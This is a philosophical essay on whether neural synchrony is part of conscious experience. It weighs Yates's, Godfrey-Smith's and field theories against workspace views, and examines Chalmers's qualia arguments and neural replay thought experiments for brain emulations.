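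Another objection is that synchrony can occur without consciousness. Neurons become excessively synchronous in epileptic seizures, and Yates cites evidence that long-range gamma coherence increases under general anaesthesia. He replies that he never claimed synchrony was enough. In his view, the synchronous groups must also represent something and include both perceptual and higher systems.

This answers the objection as far as the present evidence goes, because a rise in coherence does not show that the coherent areas are representing anything. It also makes the theory testable. Neurons in the early visual areas of anaesthetized animals still respond selectively to visual stimuli. On Yates's theory, the higher areas must either stop representing the stimulus under anaesthesia or lose synchrony with the visual areas. If researchers found higher areas representing a stimulus in synchrony with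 visual ones in a clearly unconscious person, the theory would be wrong.

Yates also thinks his theory avoids two problems raised by Ned Block. Block argued that functionalism is too liberal, because a huge group of people with signalling devices could reproduce the causal structure of a human mind yet would apparently feel nothing, and that theories tied closely to human brains are too restrictive. Yates's theory does not make the group conscious merely because it has the right causal structure, but it does allow consciousness in a silicon network that represents objects by oscillations in potential and has the right connections. Yates sees no reason to require neurons, since a neuron responds only to changes in its own electric potential and not to how the sending cell produced its spike.

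But the theory is liberal in a different way, because Yates accepts that two oscillating populations could be conscious to some degree and that consciousness is probably common in nature. For illustration, Yates borrows a causal account of representation, on which a state represents whatever reliably accompanies and causes it. Two connected electronic circuits that each start to oscillate only when a sensor detects light would both represent light on that account, and their connection could synchronize them. Unless the requirement for higher cognitive systems excludes them, they would have a trace of experience. Anyone who shares Block's doubts about the group of people will probably doubt this as well.

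### A gate that selects equally well

Suppose a gated model sends the apple's representation to all the right systems, keeps the pear's out, and updates them just as quickly when the fly lands. This would not refute Yates's claim that synchrony has causal powers of its own, because the same effect can have different causes in different systems. Water's polarity depends on its bent shape, for example, but carbonyl sulfide is polar despite being straight, because the atoms at its two ends are different and their effects do not cancel. Similarly, gates could route signals in the model while synchrony routes them in the brain.

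The gate does weaken another part of the case. Yates proposes that the function of representing something consciously is to give the content preferential and continuing access to systems that can use it, and he considers this a good fit with our ordinary idea of what consciousness does. But the gate gives the content the same access, so the fit is no reason to choose synchrony over availability. A defender of Yates's theory would have to say that experience is one way of doing a job that other mechanisms could do without experience. That position is consistent, but it would need other support.

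The redundancy problem might provide that support, since Yates thinks that availability is a functional property and so has no powers of its own. But his reasoning about water seems to apply to many patterns besides synchrony. Vogels and Abbott's gate lets through 0.4 of the signal when the gains are 1.2 for excitation and 0.8 for inhibition and both connection strengths are 1. It also lets through 0.4 when the gains are 0.6 and 0.4 and both strengths are 2. The balance of excitation and inhibition determines how much of the signal gets through, and different gains and strengths can produce the same balance, much as different materials can have the same shape.

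If a molecule's shape has powers of its own, this balance apparently does too. A theory that made balanced gating part of consciousness would then solve the redundancy problem just as well as Yates's theory does. Yates accepts that other proposals are possible, although the ones he mentions all involve patterns of oscillation. His argument may show that consciousness could depend on some pattern in the brain's activity, but it gives no reason to prefer synchrony to other patterns.

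The argument about water is itself open to question. Let B be the length of each bond, d the distance between the two hydrogen atoms, and p the polarity of a single bond. Geometry then gives

polarity of the molecule = p × √(4 − (d/B)²)

In water, d is 1.58 times B, so the polarity is about 1.23p. In a straight molecule, d is twice B and the polarity is 0. The formula contains distances and no angle, so a critic could say that the distances alone explain the polarity. Yates thinks they explain it only because having those distances is one way for the hydrogen atoms to lie in a certain direction from the oxygen. The formula gives him some support, because the distances matter only through the ratio d/B, which is the same for every molecule with this shape. The critic can answer that a ratio of two distances is nothing more than the distances.

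The same dispute arises about synchrony. Yates writes that nobody can fully explain efficient communication between groups of neurons without the phase angle between their oscillations. But a spiking model computes each neuron's voltage from the spikes that reach it, so signals from one group can get through while those from another fail, even if the program has no variable for phase. An account of every event can therefore omit synchrony, though an explanation of why volleys succeed at some times and fail at others would probably mention it. A simulation cannot show whether this gives synchrony a causal power or only makes it a useful description.

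Yates's theory therefore remains possible even if a gate selects equally well, but his argument does not make it likely that the gated model would lack experience. Someone who already believes that synchrony is part of experience can use the theory to explain how experience affects behaviour, but the argument gives a workspace theorist little reason to change their view.

### Rhythms that exist physically

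Yates requires oscillations in electric potential, so it is unclear whether a program that only calculates them would qualify. A rhythmic rate model stores each group's activity as a number. If that number rises from 7 to 8, its binary code changes from 0111 to 1000, so three of the four stored digits go down and one goes up. The voltages that store the number therefore do not rise with it.

Read literally, Yates's condition excludes rhythmic rate models and spiking models on ordinary computers. His comparison with shape suggests a looser reading, in which stored numbers could perhaps have the temporal pattern of synchronous neurons, just as plastic balls can have the shape of a water molecule. The silicon networks he describes oscillate physically, so they don't show which reading he would choose.

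Godfrey-Smith accepts that a computer could model brain rhythms, but says that performing calculations that represent oscillations is not the same as having them in the machine. His view is a form of biological naturalism, which holds that the biological details of nervous systems might affect whether a system has a mind. He claims that a brain and a computer do different things inside, however the computer is programmed. His view does not imply that two systems could do exactly the same things, inside and out, and differ in consciousness only because of their materials.

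Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two kinds of brain activity. In the first, neurons spike and affect one another across synapses, forming a network. He thinks a computer can do more than represent this network, because it can give the interactions a kind of physical reality in its hardware. The second is slower and more diffuse electrical activity, including rhythms that span large areas, in which charged particles move back and forth across the membranes of billions of cells. These rhythms and the spikes affect each other, but he holds that the rhythms are more than the spiking described at a larger scale.

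Godfrey-Smith thinks an artificial system would need hardware different from any he knows of today to have such rhythms. The sizes and shapes of its parts would affect how it maintained them, and its units would need something like cell membranes. He thinks such a device would resemble a living brain more closely than today's computers do, even if it were not alive. The introduction to the IAI News version of the article, *Studies on animal minds suggest consciousness is not computation*, goes further and suggests that perhaps only living brains can be conscious, but Godfrey-Smith's own text leaves room for artificial hardware.

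#### The evidence and his cautions

Godfrey-Smith stresses that this part of neuroscience is full of controversy. He says many neuroscientists regard the rhythms as mere by-products, like the hum of an old computer. The rhythms might also help to keep the brain's activity under control without contributing to thought or feeling. He calls the best-known proposal, that gamma rhythms bind the features of visual experience, very controversial. Oscillations also occur in jellyfish-like animals, which have no brain and are probably not conscious.

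Godfrey-Smith's positive evidence comes mainly from other animals. In flies, bees and octopuses, as in people, rhythms vary with sleep, anaesthesia and attention. Martyna Grabowska and colleagues could tell from a fly's beta rhythm which object it was attending to. When they used a reward circuit in its brain to switch its attention to an object it would normally find less interesting, the beta rhythm changed too. Godfrey-Smith admits that it would be more convincing to change the rhythm itself and find an effect on attention. He also mentions a study in which people did better at memory tasks when electrical stimulation through the scalp made one of their slow rhythms more synchronous.

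This evidence suggests that rhythms are involved in attention and memory in many species, but it is much weaker evidence that a calculated rhythm would be inadequate. The memory result shows that a rhythm can affect performance, and a rhythmic rate model might reproduce that effect. Even if flies need beta rhythms to attend, it would not follow that the rhythm has to be in the hardware.

Godfrey-Smith's argument is more speculative. A person's experience at any moment includes things like mood, energy, background sounds and the feel of the body, as well as whatever they are attending to. Brain-wide rhythms seem to him well suited to explaining this, because many influences can change them at once. The resemblance is suggestive, but a pattern of firing rates across the whole brain can also reflect many influences at once. He concludes only that electrical oscillations are probably part of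 the explanation.

#### The functionalist reply

On the rival view, as Godfrey-Smith describes it, the differences between a living system and a computer are real but do not matter. Functionalists can support this view by pointing out that simulations differ in what they preserve. A simulated storm makes nothing wet, but a program that imitates a pocket calculator does add numbers. A calculated rhythm will not produce consciousness if consciousness is like wetness, but a sufficiently accurate program will have it if, like addition, it depends only on how the parts affect one another. Godfrey-Smith's distinction between modelling a rhythm and having one does not show which comparison is right.

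His division between spikes and rhythms is also hard to apply to the gamma rhythms of CTC. In a rhythmic rate model, the stored number for the receiver's excitability changes how an incoming signal affects the next number, just as a simulated spike changes the numbers for other neurons. If changing other numbers in this way gives simulated spikes a kind of physical reality, it should do the same for simulated gamma. And a spiking model produces gamma from synaptic interactions between neurons alone.

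Gamma coherence therefore seems to belong mostly to the network activity that Godfrey-Smith thinks a computer can embody. He could reply that he is concerned with slower rhythms across large parts of the brain, or with electrical effects that do not pass through synapses. That would be a reason to doubt that any ordinary computer could be conscious, but not a reason to think that coherence between the red patch's neurons and V4 is what the computer lacks.

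#### Field theories

Johnjoe McFadden and a few others make the electrical effects central to their theories. In McFadden's theory, consciousness is information in the brain's electromagnetic field, which the currents of many neurons produce together. Synchrony matters because it strengthens the field. Ten thousand equal currents that rise and fall in step produce a field 10,000 times as strong as a single current does, but at random phases they typically produce a field only about 100 times as strong.

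On McFadden's theory, which is a minority view, a gated model would lack the relevant field. So would a spiking model on an ordinary computer, since the chip's field would reflect its circuits and not the neurons it was simulating. Oscillating hardware might qualify if its field carried the right information. The theory also requires the field to influence neurons, because otherwise a person's conscious experience could not affect what they say. Nobody knows whether the small shifts in spike timing seen in brain slices are enough.

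### What each view implies for the four designs

The table gives the consequences of each view, assuming that everything else a theory requires is in place.

| Design | If availability is enough (global workspace theory) | If synchrony is part of experience (Yates) | If the rhythm must exist physically (Godfrey-Smith) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gated model | Could be conscious | Not conscious | Not conscious |
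| Rhythmic rate model | Could be conscious | Depends on whether calculated synchrony counts | Not conscious |
| Spiking model | Could be conscious | Depends on whether calculated synchrony counts | Not conscious |
| Oscillating hardware | Could be conscious | Could be conscious | Could be conscious if its rhythms are enough like a brain's |

Someone building an emulation on an ordinary computer might keep the rhythms in case consciousness depends on them. This would help only if synchrony is part of experience and simulated synchrony counts. If availability is enough, the rhythms are unnecessary for consciousness, though they may still improve the routing. If the rhythms have to exist physically, simulating them does nothing for consciousness.

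### What synchrony researchers say about substitutes

Neuroscientists sometimes describe synchrony as necessary for consciousness. Engel and colleagues, for example, wrote in 1999 that it "may be one of the necessary conditions for the occurrence of awareness". This could mean that a human brain cannot be conscious without synchrony, or that nothing can. The first claim would still allow a substitute, just as people need a heart to live but a heart-lung machine can do its work during an operation. Only the second would rule out consciousness in a gated model.

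The reasons Engel and colleagues gave support the weaker claim. They linked synchrony to awareness because they thought that awareness requires selecting signals, and synchrony is one way to do that. They also denied holding a "40-Hz thesis", since signals can be synchronous without oscillating. A gate selects signals too, but it would not bind features together, which was the second function they gave synchrony. A model that selected signals and bound features by other means would provide everything for which they valued synchrony.

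In reply to a critic, they agreed that their methods could reveal at best some necessary components of the neural basis of conscious *behaviour*, such as reporting what one sees. They added, citing Dennett, that the gap between behaviour and experience might close if experience could be analysed functionally. Their position is compatible with a substitute for synchrony, though they did not discuss one.

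Gaillard and colleagues report that early versions of global workspace theory treated long-distance synchrony as necessary but not sufficient for conscious access. But Dehaene and Naccache's conditions for a conscious machine are global availability and self-monitoring, and do not include synchrony. The claim that synchrony is necessary therefore seems to be about how brains gain access to a content, not about what any conscious system must have.

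The usual definition of a neural correlate of consciousness does not exclude substitutes either. In *Neural correlates of consciousness*, Koch, Massimini, Boly and Tononi (2016) define it as the minimum set of neural mechanisms jointly sufficient for a particular experience. Suppose this set consists of activity in certain areas plus synchrony between them. Removing the synchrony would leave the set insufficient, but the same activity plus a suitable gate could be another sufficient set.

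Wolf Singer comes closest to a stronger claim. In his 2015 chapter, he calls it a triviality that consciousness does not exist without oscillations and synchrony, because they are as inseparable from neural processing as changes in firing rate are. For the same reason, he thinks synchrony cannot count as the neural correlate of consciousness without further specification, such as how precise and widespread it must be. His remark is about brains, in which neurons that never oscillated or synchronized would hardly be working normally. It does not carry over to a gated model, which is not a brain with its rhythms removed.

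Singer's more recent account, in *The Mind–Matter Dichotomy* (2025), would be harder for a gated model to satisfy. In this theory, the signature of conscious states is that temporal coherence binds the responses of widely distributed neurons. As in binding by synchrony, firing rates could represent an object's features, while phase relations between neurons represent which features belong together. In the earlier example of a red square and a green circle, the "red" and "square" neurons might fire at 0° and the "green" and "circle" neurons at 180°. A model that kept only the firing rates would lose the information about which color goes with which shape.

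The modeller could restore it by labelling each group, with 1 for "red" and "square" and 2 for "green" and "circle". The labels would carry the same information as the two phases if the rest of the model used them in the same way. Whether they would also preserve the unity of the experience depends on whether that unity consists in the relations between contents or in the coherence that represents them in the brain. Singer allows that "other signatures of coherence in phase space" might take the place of synchrony. A label is not one of these, but he does not argue that relations in another form would fail. He also notes that most, if not all, of the evidence behind the leading theories of consciousness is correlational, because interventions in systems as interconnected as the brain tend to change more than their target.

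Pascal Fries's claims are narrower. In the abstract of *Rhythms for Cognition*, he proposes that synchronization affects communication between groups of neurons, which leaves open what else could affect it. Yates refers readers to a 2016 chapter by Fries and Andreas Engel on oscillations, coherence and consciousness for a survey of theories that explain why synchrony accompanies consciousness without making it part of consciousness. So the strongest claim in this literature, that experience partly consists of synchrony, comes from a philosopher who presents it as a possibility.

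Singer has compared oscillators with substitutes in one respect, how well they compute. In *Oscillations in Natural Neuronal Networks*, Singer and Effenberger (2025) simulated networks whose units behaved like weights on springs. A lightly damped unit kept swinging for a while after an input, while a heavily damped one acted as a leaky integrator and returned to rest without swinging. They could therefore remove the oscillation by changing only the damping. They trained the networks to recognize handwritten digits presented one pixel at a time.

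The oscillating networks learned faster, made fewer errors and coped better with noise than networks of leaky integrators. They also outperformed several standard gated networks with the same number of adjustable values. The gates in those networks control what a unit remembers and do not choose between two senders, so the comparison did not test the kind of gate a gated model would use. More synchrony was not always better. The units of the simplest oscillating networks began almost completely in step, and this global synchrony decreased as they learned, leaving finer patterns that differed between digits.

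Singer and Effenberger conclude that oscillation is useful for computing and not merely a by-product. They wrote that no experiment had yet provided causal evidence for this in living brains, but a study by Drebitz and colleagues, published the same year, provides some for the effect of phase on single volleys. The simulations suggest that a gated model might lose some computing ability along with its rhythms, and so perhaps behave differently from the brain it copies. They do not bear on whether the model would be conscious, a question Singer and Effenberger set aside. The simulated networks also gained their advantage while running as software, with no physical oscillation, although Singer and Effenberger expect that engineers could build the same principle into analog hardware.

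## Thought experiments about swapping the routing mechanism

This thought experiment replaces coherence with a gate in a living person instead of a model. The person attends to a red patch and ignores a green one, and the V1 neurons that respond to red are coherent with V4. An experimenter scrambles the phase relation between V1 and V4 from one cycle to the next, without changing how much either area fires. At the same time, a device on the connecting fibres adjusts each signal so that V4 receives as much of it as it would have with coherence. With the smooth waves used earlier, the device has to multiply the red signal by 1.5. The person still responds to every red flicker, ignores the green ones and describes the red patch in the same words. Has their experience changed?

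The device cannot remove coherence without changing when some neurons fire. Coherence is a relation between the activity of two areas, so if every neuron in V1 and V4 fired exactly when it would have fired anyway, the areas would still be coherent. The signals can match the original ones over a tenth of a second, say, but not millisecond by millisecond.

Global workspace theory implies that the experience is the same, while Yates's theory implies that it has probably changed. Asking the person cannot settle whether it has. The best-known argument that experience would survive is about a more drastic replacement.

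### Fading and dancing qualia

In *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), the philosopher David Chalmers imagined replacing a brain's neurons with silicon chips. Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as the look of red. Chalmers argued that any system with the same functional organization as a conscious one, "at a fine enough grain", has the same kind of experiences. A system's functional organization consists of its parts, the states each part can be in, and the rules by which those states depend on one another and on input, regardless of what the parts are made of.

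Suppose that the principle is false and a silicon copy of a person would have no experience. Surgeons could turn the person into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip that does the same job. The person starts out at a basketball game, watching players in bright red and yellow, and ends up with no experience. If the experience disappeared all at once, replacing a single neuron would have ended it, and Chalmers thinks such a break would be unlike anything else in the laws of nature. If it faded, someone halfway through, whom Chalmers calls Joe, would see pale pink instead of bright red. But Joe's chips do what his neurons did, so he would still say and judge that the red was bright. He would be fully rational yet wrong about nearly everything he experienced. Chalmers finds it more plausible that experience survives the replacement.

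The dancing qualia argument also covers copies whose experience differs from the original's, such as seeing blue instead of red. If surgeons replace the brain a tenth at a time, at least one step must change the experience by an amount large enough to notice, because ten unnoticeable changes could not turn red into blue. Suppose the surgeons install the chips for that step alongside the person's own neurons, with a switch between the two. Flipping the switch back and forth would make an apple change colour before the person's eyes. Yet the person would notice nothing, even while paying full attention, because the organization that produces noticing is the same in both positions.

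Chalmers offers these thought experiments as plausibility arguments, not proofs. According to Mogensen's *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* (2025), Chalmers first thought the dancing qualia argument was stronger but now prefers the fading qualia argument.

The device on the fibres could have a switch too. If coherence is part of experience, flipping the switch would change how the red patch looks while the person stares at it and reports no change. This consequence is awkward, but Chalmers's arguments apply only if the swap preserves the person's functional organization, and the swap changes spike timing.

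### The grain of the organization

Chalmers counts a grain as fine enough if it fixes the system's behavioural dispositions, meaning how it would behave in any circumstances. He thinks the level of neurons is probably fine enough for the brain, but adds that "a coarser level might also work". The swap changes the organization at the level of neurons, because V4's neurons now respond to V1's spikes by a different rule, so the original argument does not cover it at that level. The organization may still be the same at the level of routing, and Mogensen notes that coarser replacements could preserve the organization as Chalmers defines it.

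A defender of the gated model can therefore apply the arguments at the coarser grain. In this version, surgeons replace coherence with a gating device on one connection at a time. If the experience faded along the way, a patient halfway through would be rational and attentive but badly mistaken about how the red patch looked.

A fixed multiplier of 1.5 would not be enough for the rerun, because behavioural dispositions include what the person would do if the green patch were brighter or if they were sedated. A device that calculated the two rhythms could adjust to such changes, but it would contain a small rhythmic rate model and so preserve more of the original organization than a plain gate would.

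The objection to the rerun is that it assumes what is in dispute. Chalmers chooses a grain fine enough to determine behaviour, but someone who thinks coherence is part of experience denies that this grain must also be fine enough for experience. Chalmers also relied on the finer grain in answering the philosopher John Searle. Searle had suggested that a person losing their experience might be horrified but unable to stop their own voice from saying that all was well. Chalmers replied that there was "no room" for such new beliefs, because the remaining neurons were in the same states as before. After the swap, V4's neurons fire at different times, and so, probably, do many of the neurons they drive, which leaves physical room for a difference.

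The defender can answer that beliefs depend on what they do, and that these differences in timing don't affect behaviour. On this view, which is reasonable, the person's beliefs about the red patch stay the same. The rest of the argument then depends on the assumption that a rational person would notice so large a change in experience.

Several philosophers reject that assumption. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, sees nothing absurd in introspection missing a real difference in such a case. Schwitzgebel's later book, *AI and Consciousness*, explains that introspection would miss it because the processes that lead to the person's reports will produce the same reports whether or not the experience remains. Ned Block, as Mogensen describes his view, says that Joe's introspection is plainly misfiring, and that calling Joe healthy because his organization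 is intact begs the question. Dietrich and co-authors (1998) argue that the dancing qualia argument has a gap that nobody can close.

Chalmers has a good answer to all of them. If experience could change this much unnoticed, ours might be changing constantly as the molecules in our brains shift. Coherence raises the same problem. Gamma rhythms come in short episodes, so the coherence between V1 and V4 should rise and fall many times while someone looks steadily at a patch, yet nobody reports the patch coming and going. Anyone who thinks gamma coherence is part of experience must say that people miss these changes, or that experience depends on something slower. Mogensen mentions one way people could miss them. Some researchers think experience comes in separate frames, and people would not notice the gaps between frames because they would have no experience during them.

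Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Nervous Systems, Functionalism, and Artificial Minds*, raises the more basic difficulty that functional sameness is a matter of degree. If a process takes a millisecond longer, or two processes are slightly less synchronous, the new system is only similar to the old one. Such differences would add up as the replacement went on, and experience might change with them. Chalmers has answered that neurons are noisy, so a chip need only stay within the range of a neuron's own variation. Godfrey-Smith replies that noise is part of how living systems work, and that neurons change with use, so small differences compound over time.

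Whoever is right about chips, the argument from noise does not apply to the fibre device, because the swap removes coherence permanently, while natural variation only makes it come and go.

Mogensen answers the fading argument by appealing to vagueness. Suppose that an experience is a particular synchronized pattern of activity across the brain. As chips replace neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes unclear whether it still counts as *brain* activity. It is then indeterminate whether Joe has the original experience, and he definitely has no other, such as seeing pale pink. Nobody is therefore both clearly conscious and badly mistaken.

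Mogensen's reply works less well for the fibre device, because the swap changes the pattern and leaves the brain tissue in place. The person is still clearly conscious, and if coherence is part of experience, they may have a different experience without knowing it. To use the reply here, one would have to say that a pattern with one link missing is an unclear case of the old pattern.

Block describes the debate over consciousness as a dispute about whether it depends on a computational role or on the material that fills the role (its realizer). The swap also complicates this usual description. The abstract of a keynote for ESPP (2026), a conference of philosophers and psychologists, presents the view that roles and realizers are inseparable in living, conscious beings. With coherence, the two are hard to separate even in principle. If the role is routing, coherence is part of what fills it.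 But coherence is also an abstract relation that many different cells and currents could produce, which makes it look like a role. Someone can therefore agree with Chalmers that only organization matters and still not know whether an emulation should keep coherence.

### Replaying the spikes

The fibre device removes the timing but lets V1 go on affecting V4. *Does brain activity cause consciousness?* (Gidon, Aru and Larkum, 2022) describes the opposite case, in which the timing is kept but neurons no longer affect one another. A participant sees a green light and presses a button to report it, while researchers record every spike from every neuron in her brain. Later, with no light, they use electrodes to force each neuron to repeat its recorded voltage, overriding all other influences on it. Her motor neurons fire as before, so she presses the button again. The question is whether she also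 sees green again.

Every spike comes at its original time, so the spikes in V1 and V4 are just as coherent as before. But the electrodes now determine V4's firing and V1's spikes have no effect on it, so the two areas are coherent without communicating. If the timing of spikes were enough for experience, she would see green.

In the second step of their thought experiment, Gidon and colleagues use light to block all the synapses, which changes no spikes because the electrodes already control them. In the third, they cut out the visual cortex and move it away from the rest of the brain, and the cutting could continue until the neurons were scattered far apart. Anyone who thinks that spikes alone produce experience must accept that these scattered neurons, firing at the prescribed times, would produce the experience of seeing green.

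Gidon and colleagues argue that nothing built into recurrent processing theory, higher-order theories or global workspace theory rules out a conscious replay, though supporters could add an assumption that does. Recurrent processing theory relates consciousness to feedback between areas of the cortex, and higher-order theories relate it to the brain's representation of its own states. Integrated information theory excludes a conscious replay at the first step, because the neurons can no longer affect one another. Theories based on the brain's electromagnetic field may exclude it at the third step, when moving the tissue changes the field. They might have to exclude it at the second, which blocks the synaptic currents that produce much of the field.

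Workspace theorists have a stronger reply if they take availability literally. Suppose someone asks the participant during the replay what colour she sees. Her speech neurons will do only what they did in the recording, so the green is not available to them. On this reading, replay reproduces the activity that normally accompanies a conscious content but not the availability itself. Theorists who reply this way can no longer treat a widespread burst of activity as enough for consciousness. Yates can also exclude replay, because he requires connections between the groups to keep them synchronous, and in replay the electrodes do this.

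The replay case is therefore strong evidence that timing is not sufficient for experience, at least for anyone who finds it absurd that scattered neurons could be conscious, but it leaves open whether timing is necessary. Someone who thinks experience requires both steady phase relations and neurons that affect one another can deny that the replayed brain is conscious and still hold that the fibre device changes experience.

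Gidon and colleagues compare the brain to a heart. If researchers replayed the activity of every cell in a heart, it would still pump blood, and they ask why a brain should be different. One answer is that pumping depends only on what the cells do at the time, while availability also depends on what other systems could do with the content, including things they never do.

### What would have happened

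Gidon, Aru and Larkum (2025), in *Does neural computation feel like something?*, used a simulated network of five neurons and two input nodes to test the role of counterfactuals, which are facts about what would have happened in other circumstances. Green light activated both nodes and made all five neurons fire. Red or blue light activated only one node and made only one neuron fire. They recorded the response to green and replayed it through a simulated voltage clamp, which compares each neuron's voltage with the recording and injects current only when the two differ.

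When Gidon and colleagues showed the network red light during the replay, the clamp supplied the missing input and all five neurons fired. When they showed it green light, the clamp had nothing to correct, so it injected no current and the neurons drove one another just as they would have with the clamp switched off. They call the clamp a "counterfactual eraser" because it leaves the network's response to green unchanged but prevents it from responding differently to red.

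This is a problem for functionalists who identify mental states with computations. They usually define a computation partly by how the system would respond to other inputs. By that definition, switching on the clamp changes the computation and might change the experience, although the neurons' activity is the same. Dropping that condition is no better, because a computation is then just a series of states, and even a rock passes through one. Integrated information theory avoids the contradiction, since its supporters already hold that consciousness depends on what a system could do.

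A functionalist can reply that the network may keep its own organization while the clamp prevents it from showing, just as a glass wrapped in foam is still fragile even though it would not break if someone dropped it. Gidon and colleagues count the clamp as part of the system, since the whole now responds identically to every light, so the disagreement is partly about whether the clamp belongs to the system. The paradox also depends on the clamp doing nothing, which is possible in a simulation without noise. In living neurons, as Gidon and colleagues acknowledge, a clamp would always be doing something, because it would have to cancel new noise and reintroduce the recorded noise.

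Counterfactuals also matter for the fibre device, as three versions of it show. The first calculates the rhythms that the experimenter has disrupted and sets its gates from them. The second takes its settings from the areas that control attention. The third plays back gate settings recorded earlier, when the person attended to red. All three pass the same signals while the person attends to red under the same conditions as in the recording. If the person switches attention to green, the playback device keeps favouring red.

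The phrase "exactly the signals that coherence would have passed" can therefore describe quite different devices, depending on which circumstances count. A functionalist has reason to reject the playback device and accept the one that calculates the rhythms. Someone who thinks only actual events matter must treat all three alike, and will then struggle to explain why a recording of the whole brain would be any worse.

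### What a description leaves out

The forum post *Is the mind a program?* disputes the claim that a practical computer could recreate a person's experience by simulating the brain at some coarse level. According to the post, such a level must be simple enough to simulate, contain everything that determines the experience, and be causally closed, meaning that its present state is enough to predict its future states without the details it omits.

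The author doubts that any level of the brain meets all three. For example, ATP supplies cells with energy but also carries signals between them, and its breakdown products affect how readily neurons fire, so a model that tracks only spikes leaves out something that changes the spikes. Adding ATP means also adding whatever affects ATP, and the model keeps growing. The author thinks evolution makes this likely, because natural selection reuses whatever is already there, with no pressure to keep the brain's "software" separate from its "hardware". If so, a gamma rhythm that began as a by-product of inhibition could have acquired several uses, and a gate might replace only one of them.

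If CTC is right, a model that contains only average firing rates is not causally closed, because V4's response also depends on phase. Suppose the rhythms are smooth waves at 50 cycles per second, and their phase relation takes a new random value on each cycle. The signal then typically differs from its average by 35% over one cycle, 16% over five and 5% over fifty, so a model without phases predicts poorly over 20 milliseconds and fairly well over a second. If the rhythms are coherent, the errors do not average out, and the model needs a gate. The model with a gate is causally closed only if it also contains whatever changes the gate, such as the brightness of each patch.

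The post's author accepts that closure comes in degrees, and some commenters think approximate closure would be enough. One suggests that extra code could replace a mechanism that a model leaves out, as a gate would replace coherence. Coherence seems easier to replace than ATP, because its effect on routing depends on a few measurable quantities.

But a level can be causally closed and still omit something that experience depends on. Even if coherence affected nothing, and a model could ignore it without predicting any worse, coherence might still be part of experience, although it is hard to see how anyone could find out. Yates and the workspace theorists disagree precisely about whether a description includes everything that determines experience. So a failure of closure is a good reason to distrust a gated model, but closure would show only that the model gets the brain's activity right.

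### Trying the swap on a real brain

Cases like these are most useful for revealing what people already assume. *The Neural Replay Thought Experiment* varies the physical form of a recorded pattern of brain activity to draw out readers' differing intuitions about when consciousness disappears. For example, someone who thinks the replayed participant sees green until surgeons move her visual cortex is treating distance as important. If their theory leaves out distance, they have to change either the theory or the intuition, but the case does not show which one is wrong.

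Chalmers remarks that there would be no point in performing the dancing qualia experiment, because he would clearly report no change. That is true only if the replacement works, which is an empirical question. In *AI and Consciousness*, Schwitzgebel follows the philosopher Rosa Cao in doubting that a chip could match a neuron. Small differences in timing can have large consequences, and neurons also respond to diffusing chemicals, blood flow and their own internal changes. The fibre device has less to reproduce, because it leaves every neuron in place, but nobody has shown that any gate could reproduce V4's behaviour in all conditions. Stipulating that behaviour stays the same therefore assumes that a gate can replace the original routing mechanism.

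Block has suggested to Godfrey-Smith that if large-scale brain rhythms mattered much to consciousness, electric lights should affect experience more obviously, because they constantly expose people to flicker that might disturb those rhythms. Godfrey-Smith calls this a good question but does not answer it. However, the cortex follows fast flicker poorly, so ordinary lighting may have little effect on the relevant rhythms.

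Visual implants for blind people could provide better evidence. Electrodes in the visual cortex already produce visual experiences, sometimes in colour, by forcing neurons to fire. An implant resembles a replay confined to one area, but the rest of the brain still works normally, so what the person says about the experience is informative, unlike the button press during a replay of the whole brain. Gidon and colleagues point out that if neurons must affect one another for experience to occur, then beyond a certain implant size, controlling more of the cortex should make the person see less.
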